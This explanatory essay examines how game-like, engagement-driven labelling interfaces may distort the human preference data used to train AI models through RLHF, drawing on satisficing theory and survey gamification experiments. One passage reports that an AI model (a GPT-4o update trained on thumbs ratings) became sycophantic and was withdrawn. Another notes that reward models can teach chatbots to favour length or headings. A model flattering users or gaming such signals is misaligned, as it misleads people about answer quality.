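# How engagement-driven interface design affects the human preference data used to align AI

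## How human judgements become training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements about its output. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices, train a second model to predict them, and train the original model to write answers that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers still rely on it for judgements that are hard to write down as rules, such as whether the tone is right or when a frank answer becomes harmful.

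People make these choices on screens that vary in design. Some are plain forms for paid workers, while others borrow from games and social media, with points, leaderboards, one-tap votes or dilemmas that are fun to share. These borrowed features are meant to increase engagement, which here means how much and how willingly people take part, measured by volume, time spent, return visits or reported enjoyment. An engaging screen can bring in far more answers than a dull one, but whether those answers still reflect what people prefer depends on what happens between the click and the finished model.

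### From a click to a chatbot

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of good responses until it reliably answers questions instead of continuing the text. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the reward model.

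Suppose an annotator (a person who labels data for a project) compares two answers to "How can I improve my sleep quality?", a prompt Lambert uses to show how much the format of an answer can vary. Answer A is one sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine, and a quiet, dark bedroom. Answer B gives similar advice at greater length, under headings, with numbered steps and a rule of thumb at the end. The annotator clicks B. That click is a preference label, a recorded human judgement about AI outputs, usually which of two answers is better.

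Developers commonly reduce the annotator's response to a winner and a loser before training, which discards much of the detail. The screen may have offered five options, from "A much better" to "B much better", or eight, as in some early work at the AI company Anthropic, but the record reads only "B over A". It does not show whether the annotator found the numbered steps useful, or whether she skimmed both answers and settled for a choice that was good enough to move on, which survey researchers call satisficing. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen, so both can be wrong.

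The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score. The standard link between scores and clicks is the Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. In words, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. In symbols, if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers:

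P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. If the annotator clicks B when the reward model already had B one point ahead of A, the penalty is 0.31. If the model had B one point behind, the penalty is 1.31, and training raises B's score relative to A's.

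The formula assumes that each answer has a real underlying strength and that each click is a noisy reading of it. It accounts for people sometimes picking the weaker answer, more often when the two are close, but not for people who have no preference or who follow a rule unrelated to quality. If someone always clicks the longer answer, their clicks count as evidence that longer answers are better.

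In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind the pipeline: that the person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many people's answers recovers the truth when they disagree. They think these assumptions are probably close enough to true when one answer is plainly better, but expect them to fail more on unfamiliar or value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. This is a problem because developers most need human labels for these judgements.

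In the last step, the chatbot generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. No person reads most of these answers. If the reward model has learned from a few thousand hurried clicks to give higher scores to answers with headings, training will make the chatbot use more headings on every subject it can discuss.

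Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, but it needs the same labels. Developers also get many labels from AI models, which are much cheaper than people. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

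### Where the judgements come from

Human judgements about AI reach developers through four main settings, and each has its own reason to want engagement.

Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular chatbots. AI companies hire annotators directly or buy labels from vendors. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives Scale AI, Appen and Outlier as examples and puts the number of human preference samples used in training in the millions. Lambert describes a fairly small contract as costing about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly deliveries, and he expects the buyer to throw out more of the early batches because of quality problems. At these prices, there is a financial motive to keep annotators working longer and faster, because they then produce more labels for the same money.

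*GameLabel-10K* (Zhou, 2024) describes an experiment that replaced some of the advertisements in a mobile historical strategy game with a labelling task. Players saw a prompt and two AI-generated images, chose the better match, and earned in-game currency. In three weeks, 188 players produced just under 10,000 usable labels, at a cost of roughly $8 in lost advertising revenue. Comparing two long chatbot answers would take more effort than comparing images, which people can do at a glance. Even so, the low cost could appeal to a company paying half a million dollars for labels.

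Public voting sites don't pay their participants. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors (called voters here) compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote, and the votes produce a public ranking. Such sites need many votes because a new model's rank means little until the model has been through many comparisons. Money now depends on the ranking too. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Votes on Arena may be used only to evaluate models and never enter anyone's training data, but a company that wants a high rank still has an obvious reason to train its models to give answers voters like.

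The third setting is the product itself. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and occasionally shows a user two answers and asks them to choose one. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) argue that users are numerous and are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but have no incentive to choose carefully. The company also can't insert test questions, because it doesn't control what users ask.

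Most users give no feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart reaction. Written feedback is also scarce. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any, some of it as terse as "wrong". Companies still use these signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

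The motive inside products is retention. In the work of Han and colleagues, engagement brought in labels and also helped determine which clicks counted as preferences. They chose the heart over other signals partly because it correlated with users coming back. A ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. They present the heart as a practical stand-in for satisfaction and use separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

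Finally, researchers invite the public to state moral or political values directly. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where visitors decide whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. Participation is voluntary and the site recruits through publicity, so the dilemmas have to be vivid enough for visitors to finish and share them. The answers rarely go directly into a chatbot's reward model. They matter more as evidence of what the public wants from AI systems, which developers or regulators may use to write rules.

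### What a better design improves

A game element is a feature borrowed from games, such as points, levels, streaks, leaderboards, timers or a story. People who say game elements "work" may mean that more people answer, that people enjoy answering more, or that the answers reflect people's views better. A design can achieve any of these without the others.

Zhou's game shows that a large volume of answers doesn't guarantee quality. It collected many answers, but 16 of the 188 players supplied nearly half of them. Zhou did not survey the players, so we don't know whether they enjoyed the game. To measure quality, he mixed in gold questions, which are tasks with known answers hidden among ordinary ones to check whether people are taking care. In each, one image came from an entirely different prompt, so the right choice was obvious. The average player got 74% of them right, where guessing would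 get 50%, and Zhou suspected that many players weren't reading the prompt in detail. He removed the weak performers, so the average label in the dataset came from someone who scored 83%. Even that score only shows that players were looking, and it can't show whether their choices between two reasonable images matched their taste.

A good answer is both reliable and valid. It is reliable if the same person gives it again when asked the same thing, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues found an example of unreliable ratings in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. A user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot replied with a greeting and an offer of help. One annotator rated this exchange three times on a 100-point scale and gave it 10, 50 and 100. If she had given it 50 every time, her ratings would have been reliable. But if the project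 wanted to know how informative the reply was and she was scoring how friendly it sounded, they would not have been valid, and asking her again would not have revealed the mistake.

Developers seldom ask the same person to judge the same answers twice, so figures on the reliability of preference labels are scarce. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that use remembered information about their users, includes one small test. Ten participants compared pairs of answers side by side, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59%, not far above chance, where they had called it "slightly better". With so few participants, the exact percentages deserve little weight. The pattern is plausible, though, and it suggests that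 a timer or a points counter would most easily sway choices between answers that people find nearly equal.

Little is known about how much such screen details matter. Lambert calls the interface for collecting preferences "more of an art than a science" and writes that the effect of subtle interface changes on how people interact with a model is not well studied. The current edition of his book, dated 29 November 2026, still lists how to measure a user interface's impact in the data as an open question.

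There is only a little direct evidence. Zhou briefly gave his players a "tie" button but removed it after finding that some pressed it by default, even when one image was clearly better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports a more systematic study. Participants compared two short routes of a vehicle on a grid, where it lost points for moving and gained them for collecting coins and reaching a goal. One route could have collected more points so far while the other showed better driving decisions, so either choice could be defensible. With the scoring rules unchanged, showing people the totals relevant to one of these standards, or training them to apply it, moved their stated preferences close to that standard. Changing only the wording of the question also had an effect, but it was reliable only for some standards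 in some settings.

Judging a vehicle on a grid is very different from judging two paragraphs about sleep. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to a game-like or a plain interface for comparing chatbot answers. Most of the evidence on game elements therefore has to come from surveys, labelling work and moral games, where researchers have run such comparisons.

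## Why people give good-enough answers

Annotators are in much the same position as people filling in a long survey. There are many questions, each takes some thought, and nobody is likely to notice a careless answer. Survey researchers have studied how people respond in this situation since the 1980s, and their main explanation is satisficing, which means settling for an answer that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon had applied the term to decisions in 1956. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) proposed that survey respondents satisfice when finding the best answer would take too much effort, and Jon Krosnick, a psychologist, set out the full theory in 1991.

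### The work behind an answer

The theory starts with how people answer questions when they make an effort. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides the process into four steps. People interpret the question, recall relevant beliefs and feelings, weigh these to reach a judgement, and report it by choosing one of the options.

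An annotator comparing a short answer about sleep (A) with a long one (B) first has to decide what "better" means, such as more accurate or more useful to someone lying awake. She then reads both answers and recalls what she knows about sleep. Next, she weighs B's extra detail against A's brevity, and finally she records her judgement, perhaps by clicking "B slightly better". An opinion survey gives people little to read, so the second step happens mostly in memory. In a comparison, much of the material is on the screen, so an annotator can skip that step by not reading it.

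In *Survey Research*, Krosnick (1999) calls carrying out all four steps thoroughly "optimising". In weak satisficing, people go through every step hastily. The annotator might read the first few lines of each answer, notice that B covers more, and click B. In strong satisficing, people skip recalling and weighing. They look for a cue for an answer they could easily defend, and if they find none, they pick arbitrarily. The annotator might click B because it is longer, without reading either answer.

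Krosnick treats optimising and strong satisficing as two ends of a scale, with many degrees of effort in between. A rater who chooses hastily still responds partly to what the answers say, whereas one who simply picks the longer answer would make the same choice even if that answer were nonsense.

### What makes people cut corners

Krosnick names three causes: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, give his formula for how they combine:

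Likelihood of satisficing = (a₁ × task difficulty) / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The a's are weights for how much each cause matters. Because ability and motivation are multiplied, a drop in one raises the result more when the other is low. Suppose all the weights are 1 and the difficulty is 2. For someone with ability 4, halving motivation from 4 to 2 raises the result from 0.125 to 0.25. For someone with ability 2, the same drop raises it from 0.25 to 0.5, which is twice the increase. The formula can give results above 1, so it is better read as a sketch of how the causes combine than as a way to calculate a probability.

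Difficulty depends on how hard it is to understand the question and recall relevant information, and Krosnick also counts a fast pace and distractions. Ability includes practice at thinking about the topic and having already formed a view on it. Motivation depends on whether people like thinking, care about the topic and believe their answers will be useful, and on how tired they are. An annotator with no legal training who compares two long answers about tax law at the end of a shift has a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. A countdown timer or an animated scoreboard might raise her motivation, but by Krosnick's account it would also make the task harder.

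Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 journal articles from 1987 to 2015 that used satisficing theory. Of those that examined task difficulty, 74% reported a significant effect on how people answered. The figure was 68% for motivation (39 of 57 articles) and 61% for ability. The idea that the causes multiply has weaker support, since only half of the 64 articles that examined more than one cause reported an interaction. These figures probably overstate the support for the theory, because journals prefer to publish positive results. Roberts and colleagues also found that researchers had little interest in trying to disprove the theory. When the expected pattern didn't appear, researchers tended to conclude that their respondents weren't satisficing.

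Roberts and colleagues did not count enjoyment of the survey as a separate category in their review, which is a more specific gap for anyone interested in entertaining interfaces. The articles on motivation mostly looked at things like interest in the topic or belief that the survey was worthwhile, and four looked at incentives.

### Satisficing with two answers on the screen

The table pairs each form of satisficing in surveys with its closest counterpart when people compare chatbot answers. These pairings are analogies, and some fit better than others.

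| Form | In a survey | In a comparison of two chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the first acceptable option | Ticking an early item on a list | Reading answer A, finding it fine and clicking it |
| Straight-lining | Giving every item in a grid the same rating | Clicking left, pair after pair |
| Agreeing by default | Agreeing with a statement and also with its opposite | Accepting whatever a confident answer asserts |
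| "Don't know" | Choosing "no opinion" to avoid thinking | Voting "tie" to avoid reading |
| Following a cue | Taking a hint from the wording of the question | Always choosing the longer answer |
| Random answers | Ticking any box | Clicking either side |
| Speeding | Finishing sooner than careful reading allows | Voting before there was time to read both answers |

Choosing an option because of its position is one of the better-supported forms of good-enough answering. According to Krosnick, people tend to favour the early options when they read a list of distinct options and the late ones when they hear it. Readers start at the top and look for reasons to accept each option. They usually find one, so later options get less thought. Listeners can't dwell on an option before the next one arrives, and they remember the last one best. In the review by Roberts and colleagues, 22 of 33 articles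 on order effects reported results that fitted the theory, and 6 reported results against it.

Comparisons of chatbot answers don't obviously follow the pattern for readers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human comparisons, annotators favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points. This may be because stronger models wrote more of the second answers, or because the answer people read last leaves a stronger impression. With long answers, as with options read aloud, people may have partly forgotten the first by the time they finish the second.

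If developers randomly swap the sides on which answers appear, people who always click left add noise but don't favour any kind of answer. Swapping doesn't help with people who always click the longer answer, because an answer is the same length on either side. Choosing by length is a shortcut, a simple rule used in place of judgement that pushes errors in one direction. Collecting more labels from people who use the same shortcut only makes the wrong pattern clearer.

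Agreeing by default is harder to apply to preference data. Krosnick reports that across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. The two figures should match if people have no bias towards agreeing. A side-by-side comparison has the advantage of offering no statement to agree with. However, Krosnick also cites evidence that people tend to believe an assertion at first and doubt it only on reflection, so a hurried annotator may miss false claims in a confident answer. Satisficing is probably not the only cause of agreeing by default, because some people are agreeable by temperament. Only 8 of the 24 articles on this habit in the review reported results that fitted satisficing theory, and 6 reported the reverse.

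Straight-lining is one reason to prefer comparisons over ratings. When survey researchers ask people to rate a list of values such as equality and freedom, a respondent can straight-line by calling them all very important. Ranking forces her to choose. Krosnick cites several studies in which rankings were more reliable than ratings, and notes that the ratings became equally valid once researchers removed the people who had straight-lined. He also notes that ratings are quicker and that people enjoy them more, even though they were less reliable in these studies.

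*Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) reports a similar difference for written answers. Annotators judged how well responses to vaccine worries fitted the reader's opinions. They agreed on 57.3% of labels when comparing two responses and on 44.2% when scoring one at a time. Part of the gap could come from the number of options, since people agree by chance more often when they have fewer to choose from.

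Survey evidence gives some support to Zhou's decision to remove the "tie" button from his labelling game. Krosnick found that offering a "no opinion" option generally doesn't make the remaining answers more reliable. When researchers press people who chose that option to answer anyway, their answers are valid and predict other things about them. "Don't know" answers also become more common late in a questionnaire, as people tire. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had received the same helpfulness score, so apparent ties can hide real preferences. But when researchers ask about invented topics without offering an opt-out, some people give opinions on them.

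Random clicking is hard to detect in a single label because it looks like an honest choice between two close answers. Only 2 of the 141 articles in the review measured it. Speed is ambiguous too, since a fast annotator may be an expert. Of 20 articles on answering speed, 10 reported results that fitted the theory and 8 reported results that went against it. *Cascading Biases* (2022), which applies Krosnick's ideas to crowd workers writing reading-comprehension questions, notes that a worker who keeps reusing a pattern may have lost interest or may have found a method that works.

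### Careful people without a settled preference

Satisficing means giving a good-enough answer when more effort would have produced a better one, but sometimes people have no better answer to give. The political scientist Philip Converse drew attention to this in 1964, with interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. He later used the term "non-attitudes" for these unstable answers from people who have no real opinion to report.

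On one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, Converse's data closely fitted a simple model in which a small group held firm views and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin each time. To test whether the questions were badly worded, Converse picked out people who had raised a topic themselves earlier in the interview. Their answers to the standard question on that topic were much more stable, which suggests that the wording was adequate for people who cared about the topic.

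In Zaller and Feldman's (1992) less bleak explanation, most people hold a mixture of ideas on political issues and answer from whichever ones come to mind at that moment. An answer can then change from one interview to the next and still reflect something the person believes.

People can also put a preference together while answering, from whatever the task brings to mind. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

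- The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when they name a price and on the chances of winning when they choose. It is unclear which answer, if either, reflects their true preference.

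The format of a labelling task can have a similar effect. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people filled in a missing number to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the one that saved more lives. When people choose, they seem to rely on whatever they consider most important, which is easier than working out a trade-off and easier to justify. An annotator who thinks accuracy matters most might therefore give it more weight when picking between two answers than when scoring each one.

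Carelessness doesn't explain these results. Economists who doubted the casino finding repeated the experiment with larger payoffs, and one of them put the money on the desk in front of the participants. The reversals became somewhat less common in that study but didn't disappear. Researchers eventually eliminated them in artificial markets, using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. These methods do much more than get people to pay attention, and it's unclear whether they helped people discover what they preferred or just taught them to be consistent.

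This is why an attentive annotator can give an unstable label. On Monday she remembers a friend with insomnia and prefers the detailed answer about sleep. On Thursday she imagines reading it on her phone in the dark and prefers the short one. She reads both answers carefully each time. This could partly explain why the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* so often changed which answer they preferred after three days.

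Such labels can still be useful. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues regard an annotator who would choose A over B in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this means A scores about 1.1 points higher than B. But labels alone don't distinguish this annotator from one who has no preference, or from one whose choices depend on which answer appears first. Better motivation might stop annotators from following the order on the screen, but those without a preference would still not have one.

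### Two predictions about entertaining design

By Krosnick's formula, people should satisfice less if they enjoy the task, because enjoyment raises their motivation. *Increasing survey engagement through gamification and the use of mobile devices* (Ackehurst and Polvere, 2016) reviews the case for livelier surveys. Dull online surveys have a reputation for making people rush, answer at random and drop out, so a livelier one might keep their attention and produce better data. The review also notes that most of the claimed benefits remained unproven for lack of experiments.

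The pessimistic prediction is that a game will draw people's effort away from answering well, because they may want to finish the level, raise their score or see what happens next. If every click earns points, for example, they can score fastest by clicking without reading. Motivation in Krosnick's formula means motivation to answer well, and someone can be very keen to play but have little of it.

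In his review, Krosnick cites studies in which inducements to answer carefully reduced "don't know" answers, but also a 1980 study of incentives in mail surveys in which such answers became more common when people's own motivation to answer well had been undermined. A reward could therefore make people answer more or less carefully, depending on what they think it is for.

An experiment could test the two predictions by randomly assigning people to a plain or a playful version of the same comparisons. If the optimistic prediction is right, people using the playful version should more often choose the same answer when the sides are swapped or when they see the pair again days later, and they should catch more planted errors. Their advantage should be largest for long, difficult answers and late in a session, when people using the plain version have become bored.

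If the pessimistic prediction is right, players should complete more comparisons and report more fun, but their choices should be no more consistent, or less so. Their errors should also depend on the scoring rule. Points for each comparison would encourage rushing, while points for matching the majority would encourage people to guess others' choices. If researchers changed only the scoring rule, keeping the story and artwork the same, and the errors changed too, the rule would be the likely cause.

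More labels and more enjoyment wouldn't settle the matter, because both predictions allow for them. Extra time on the page wouldn't either, because people may spend it watching animations. Higher scores on gold questions prove little if those questions earn points, because answering carefully then also helps people do well in the game. Dropout can also mislead, because a dull version may lose its least interested participants early and keep the more careful ones. The game could then have the worse average even if it made nobody less careful. Comparing the first few answers, before many people have left, would reduce this problem.

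Both predictions are about effort, but a game could also change what people have in mind when they judge. Ackehurst and Polvere report a concern that game elements shift respondents' frame of reference, and a counterargument that a game may better reflect the setting in which people would really make the choice. For instance, a story that casts annotators as doctors with a full waiting room might make short answers look better. If people in both versions were equally consistent and caught the same number of errors but preferred different answers, the game would probably have changed their preferences rather than their effort.

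## What happens when surveys are made entertaining

Survey researchers have compared entertaining questionnaires with plain ones since at least 2011, and the results partly support each prediction. People usually enjoy the entertaining version more, and in a large experiment with children it also greatly reduced straight-lining. But in a study of daily feelings, people who earned virtual coins for answering were slightly less consistent than people who earned nothing.

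These experiments test very different designs. *A review of issues in gamified surveys* (Keusch and Zhang, 2017) found that researchers use the word "gamification" for anything from rewording a question to sound like a game to sending respondents' avatars through a fantasy land. A result for one kind of game may not hold for another. Most experiments also change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which game element caused a result.

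### Enjoyment and completion

In *All fun and games?* (2011), Downes-Le Guin, Mechling and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the same questionnaire. One had only text, another added decorative visuals, and a third built visual elements into the way people answered. In the fourth, respondents created an avatar and crossed a fantasy world by answering questions about energy, collecting swords and shields along the way, according to *The rules of the game*, Research Live's report on the conference talk.

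At the end, everyone rated their enjoyment on the same plain text page, so a prettier rating scale couldn't inflate the scores. People enjoyed the fantasy game and the version with built-in visuals more, even though both took longer. However, fewer than 60% of people finished the fantasy game, compared with more than 90% for each of the other versions. Loading the game or reading its instructions seemed to deter people. The game also did not reduce satisficing.

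Because so many people quit the fantasy game, its enjoyment scores come mostly from those who liked it enough to stay. The version with built-in visuals doesn't have this problem, because nearly everyone finished it. It made the survey more enjoyable without the cost of building a fantasy world.

In *Gamification of Online Surveys*, Harms, Biegler and colleagues turned an Austrian survey about sport into a game that looked like Super Mario. Respondents answered yes-or-no questions by kicking a football to one side of a goal, and threw a javelin to show how strongly they agreed with a statement. They earned coins to buy hats and sunglasses for their avatars, and everyone who finished won a gold medal. The game took 247 hours to design, build and test, compared with 6 for the plain version.

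Thirty people opened each version. Twenty-one finished the game and 26 finished the plain survey, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who finished the game took about 19 minutes, compared with 9 for the plain survey, and rated it more fun (3.3 against 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 4). Dropouts probably don't explain the whole gap in enjoyment. Even if all nine people who quit the game had scored it 0, its average would have been 2.3, the same as the plain survey's. But people felt less confident using the game.

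Smaller changes can also lower completion rates. Warnock and Gantz emailed a survey about restaurants to a research panel in Birmingham, Alabama, sending half the panel a standard version and the other half a lightly gamified one. Of the people who opened the standard version, 49.3% completed it, compared with 39.0% for the gamified version. Those who finished the gamified version didn't enjoy it more than those who finished the standard one.

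The results for individual questions were mixed. Fewer people answered when they had to name exactly five adjectives in 15 seconds than when they could take their time. But more people answered a guess-the-city quiz when it came with the words "SPEED COUNTS!" and livelier fonts and colours. More people also rated what they wanted from a city's restaurants when they knew they would get a description of their personality afterwards. Warnock and Gantz concluded that feedback was promising, while explicit time limits and rules seemed harmful.

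*Effects of gamification on participation and data quality* (Cechanowicz, Gutwin and colleagues, 2013) reports a market research study that measured how many survey questions people would answer by choice, which completion rates don't show. The study compared an industry-standard survey with three gamified versions and had over 600 participants. They had to answer only one question to get paid, and could carry on if they were having fun. The games included guessing a brand as its logo slowly appeared, matching slogans to companies, and a five-second quiz, according to The CommerceLab's *From pay to play?* (2013). Even a "thin veneer" of game elements increased the number of questions people chose to answer.

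Cechanowicz and colleagues also found cases where game elements compromised the answers, and they redesigned these elements without losing the motivational benefits. This suggests that at least some of the harm comes from details that designers can fix. Whether a detail does harm also depends on what the researchers want to know. A five-second quiz may suit an advertiser who wants to know which brands people recognise at a glance, but it would be a poor way to find out which of two long chatbot answers is more accurate.

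### Straight-lining and attention

The clearest improvement in how people answered comes from an experiment by Mavletova (2014) with 1,050 Russian children aged 7 to 15. NeoAcademic's *Gamifying Surveys to Increase Completion Rate and Data Quality*, a blog post about the study, describes three versions of the survey. The first was plain text. The second added pictures, background colours and interactive controls such as sliders. The third was a game in which children chose an avatar and travelled through the Antarctic, where they had to tell penguins about themselves to get home. They also played mini-games between sections.

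Straight-lining, or giving the same answer over and over, fell from 11.4% in the text version to 3.2% in the game and 2.8% in the visual version, so the drop didn't require the story or the penguins. Both livelier versions also led children to pick the middle option less often. The three versions did not differ in how often children chose extreme options, how much they favored answers that would make them look good, or how much they wrote in reply to open questions.

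Less straight-lining is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that the children thought harder, because a child who drags each slider to a random place won't straight-line either. The benefit may also be smaller in comparisons of chatbot answers, where randomly swapping the sides already limits the harm from people who always click left. Nothing in this experiment suggests that a livelier screen would stop people from always choosing the longer answer.

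The game also took longer, at 19.4 minutes compared with 13.9 for the text version. The children don't seem to have minded the extra time, since all three groups gave similar estimates of how long the survey had taken. Among children using computers, dropout was about the same in all three groups. Among the 136 who used mobile devices, it was lowest for the game and highest for the text version. Children skipped more questions in the game, but this difference disappeared once Mavletova left out the questions that needed Flash, a browser add-on that not every device had.

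Suleymanov and Lebedev (2024) randomly assigned 128 students to a plain web survey or one with emojis on the answer scales and motivating memes between sets of questions. The students' pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, suggested that they worked harder in the version with memes. However, the students' own ratings, mouse movements and completion times all suggested more effort in the plain version. Attention was higher in the version with memes, but the quality of the answers did not differ.

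Suleymanov and Lebedev think the memes may have increased both mental load and motivation, so that the two effects cancelled out. This fits Krosnick's formula, in which the likelihood of satisficing stays the same if difficulty and motivation rise by the same proportion. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference in quality. With 64 people in each group, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation and will often miss smaller ones.

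*Personality and Games*, by Triantoro, Benbunan-Fich and Gopal, reports a more favourable result from an experiment with 694 students. One group started with a plain personality survey, and the other started with a game that had an avatar, a timer, puzzles and a score. The analysis used only the survey each student took first, and showed that the game increased enjoyment and attention. When students rated the game elements separately, they liked animation best and the timer least.

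The finding on attention may be unreliable. Students rated their own attention, and people who have just enjoyed something may overestimate how closely they attended to it. The game also had only 15 personality questions, while the plain survey had 44, and it is easier to stay attentive through a shorter questionnaire. The simple correlation between playing the game and reporting more attention was only 0.04, and for enjoyment it was 0.03. The larger effects come from a statistical model that also includes the students' personality traits and their interactions with the game.

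### Coins, streaks and repeated questions

Labelling chatbot answers is more repetitive than filling in one survey, because people make the same kind of judgement again and again, often for a reward each time. The most similar survey experiments use experience sampling, in which people report how they feel several times a day, usually on their phones. Participants tend to skip more and more surveys as a study goes on, which gives researchers a reason to try rewards.

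In *Real-time incentivizing survey completion with game-based rewards in experience sampling research*, Dejonckheere, Verdonck and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 193 people to a standard experience sampling study or a gamified version. Everyone received ten prompts a day, for ten days, to complete a short survey. Dejonckheere describes the rewards in *Should you gamify your ESM / EMA study?*, a post on the blog of m-Path, the app the team used. People in the gamified group saw fireworks and received virtual coins after each survey, with bonuses for streaks. They could save the coins or spend them on fun facts and personalised graphs. The other group received nothing extra.

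The coins increased response rates only among people who often bought things with them. These people also opened the surveys sooner after each prompt. Fun facts and personal graphs worked about equally well on average. Dejonckheere concludes that spending the coins motivated people, since receiving them wasn't enough.

The experiment can't establish that conclusion on its own, though it may be right. The experiment randomized who could earn coins, but participants chose how often to spend them. People also had to complete surveys to earn coins, so those who answered more had more to spend. Some frequent buyers may have been conscientious people who would have answered most of the prompts anyway.

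To measure reliability, the researchers repeated a question within the same survey. If someone rates her sadness at 40 out of 100 and then at 55 a few minutes later, her mood probably hasn't changed that much. People in the gamified group gave slightly less consistent ratings. The evidence for this loss of reliability is stronger than the evidence for the gain in responses among frequent buyers, because it comes from comparing the two randomly assigned groups.

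The two groups took equally long to complete the surveys, so the coins don't seem to have made people rush. A researcher who checked only completion times would have missed the problem. The same could happen in labelling, where an annotator might spend the usual time on a comparison while thinking partly about her streak.

The most obvious explanation for the lower reliability is that the rewards distracted people from the questions. People in the gamified group may also have answered at less suitable moments because they didn't want to miss a reward. Interviews in *Burden and Inattentive Responding in a 12-Month Intensive Longitudinal Study* show how this can happen. Participants in that study had to answer at least eight surveys a day to qualify for payment. One woman described answering with "half-greasy hands" while cooking because she still needed a few more. Another said she didn't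 bother on days when she had no chance of reaching eight. A streak bonus could create similar pressure, though these interviews can't show that it did in Dejonckheere's experiment.

If the second explanation is correct, the least consistent answers should be the extra ones that people would otherwise have skipped. Researchers could then keep the coins but drop the streak bonuses, so that people would lose less by missing an inconvenient prompt. If the coins distract people at all times, that change wouldn't help much.

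A small loss of reliability can be worth accepting if a game brings in enough extra answers. When errors are random and independent, the uncertainty in an average equals the typical error of one answer divided by the square root of the number of answers. If a game makes the typical error 5% larger, researchers need about 10% more answers to get an equally precise average, because 1.05 squared is about 1.10. With 30% more answers, the average would be more precise than without the game, but it may not be if the extra answers come only from people who were already keen.

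Gamification had a better result in another experience-sampling experiment, the field study in *Gamification of mobile experience sampling improves data quality and quantity*. Participants described where they were, and then rated the quality of such descriptions by playing a game. Those who used the gamified version wrote significantly better descriptions, responded slightly more often, and volunteered significantly more data.

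The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. Other people can judge whether a description of a place is clear and detailed, so a participant who knows that others will rate her description has a reason to write a good one. Nobody else can check whether a participant's sadness is 40 or 55 out of 100. A preference between two chatbot answers is partly checkable, because other people can check whether an answer gets a fact wrong but not which tone the rater likes better.

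### When the game changes the question

Game elements can also change answers without making people less careful. In *More than a game*, an account of more than thirty market research industry tests with over 5,000 participants, Deborah Sleep of the agency Engage Research describes a question about favourite foods. People who were just asked to list their favourites named six on average, while those given two minutes to make the list named 35.

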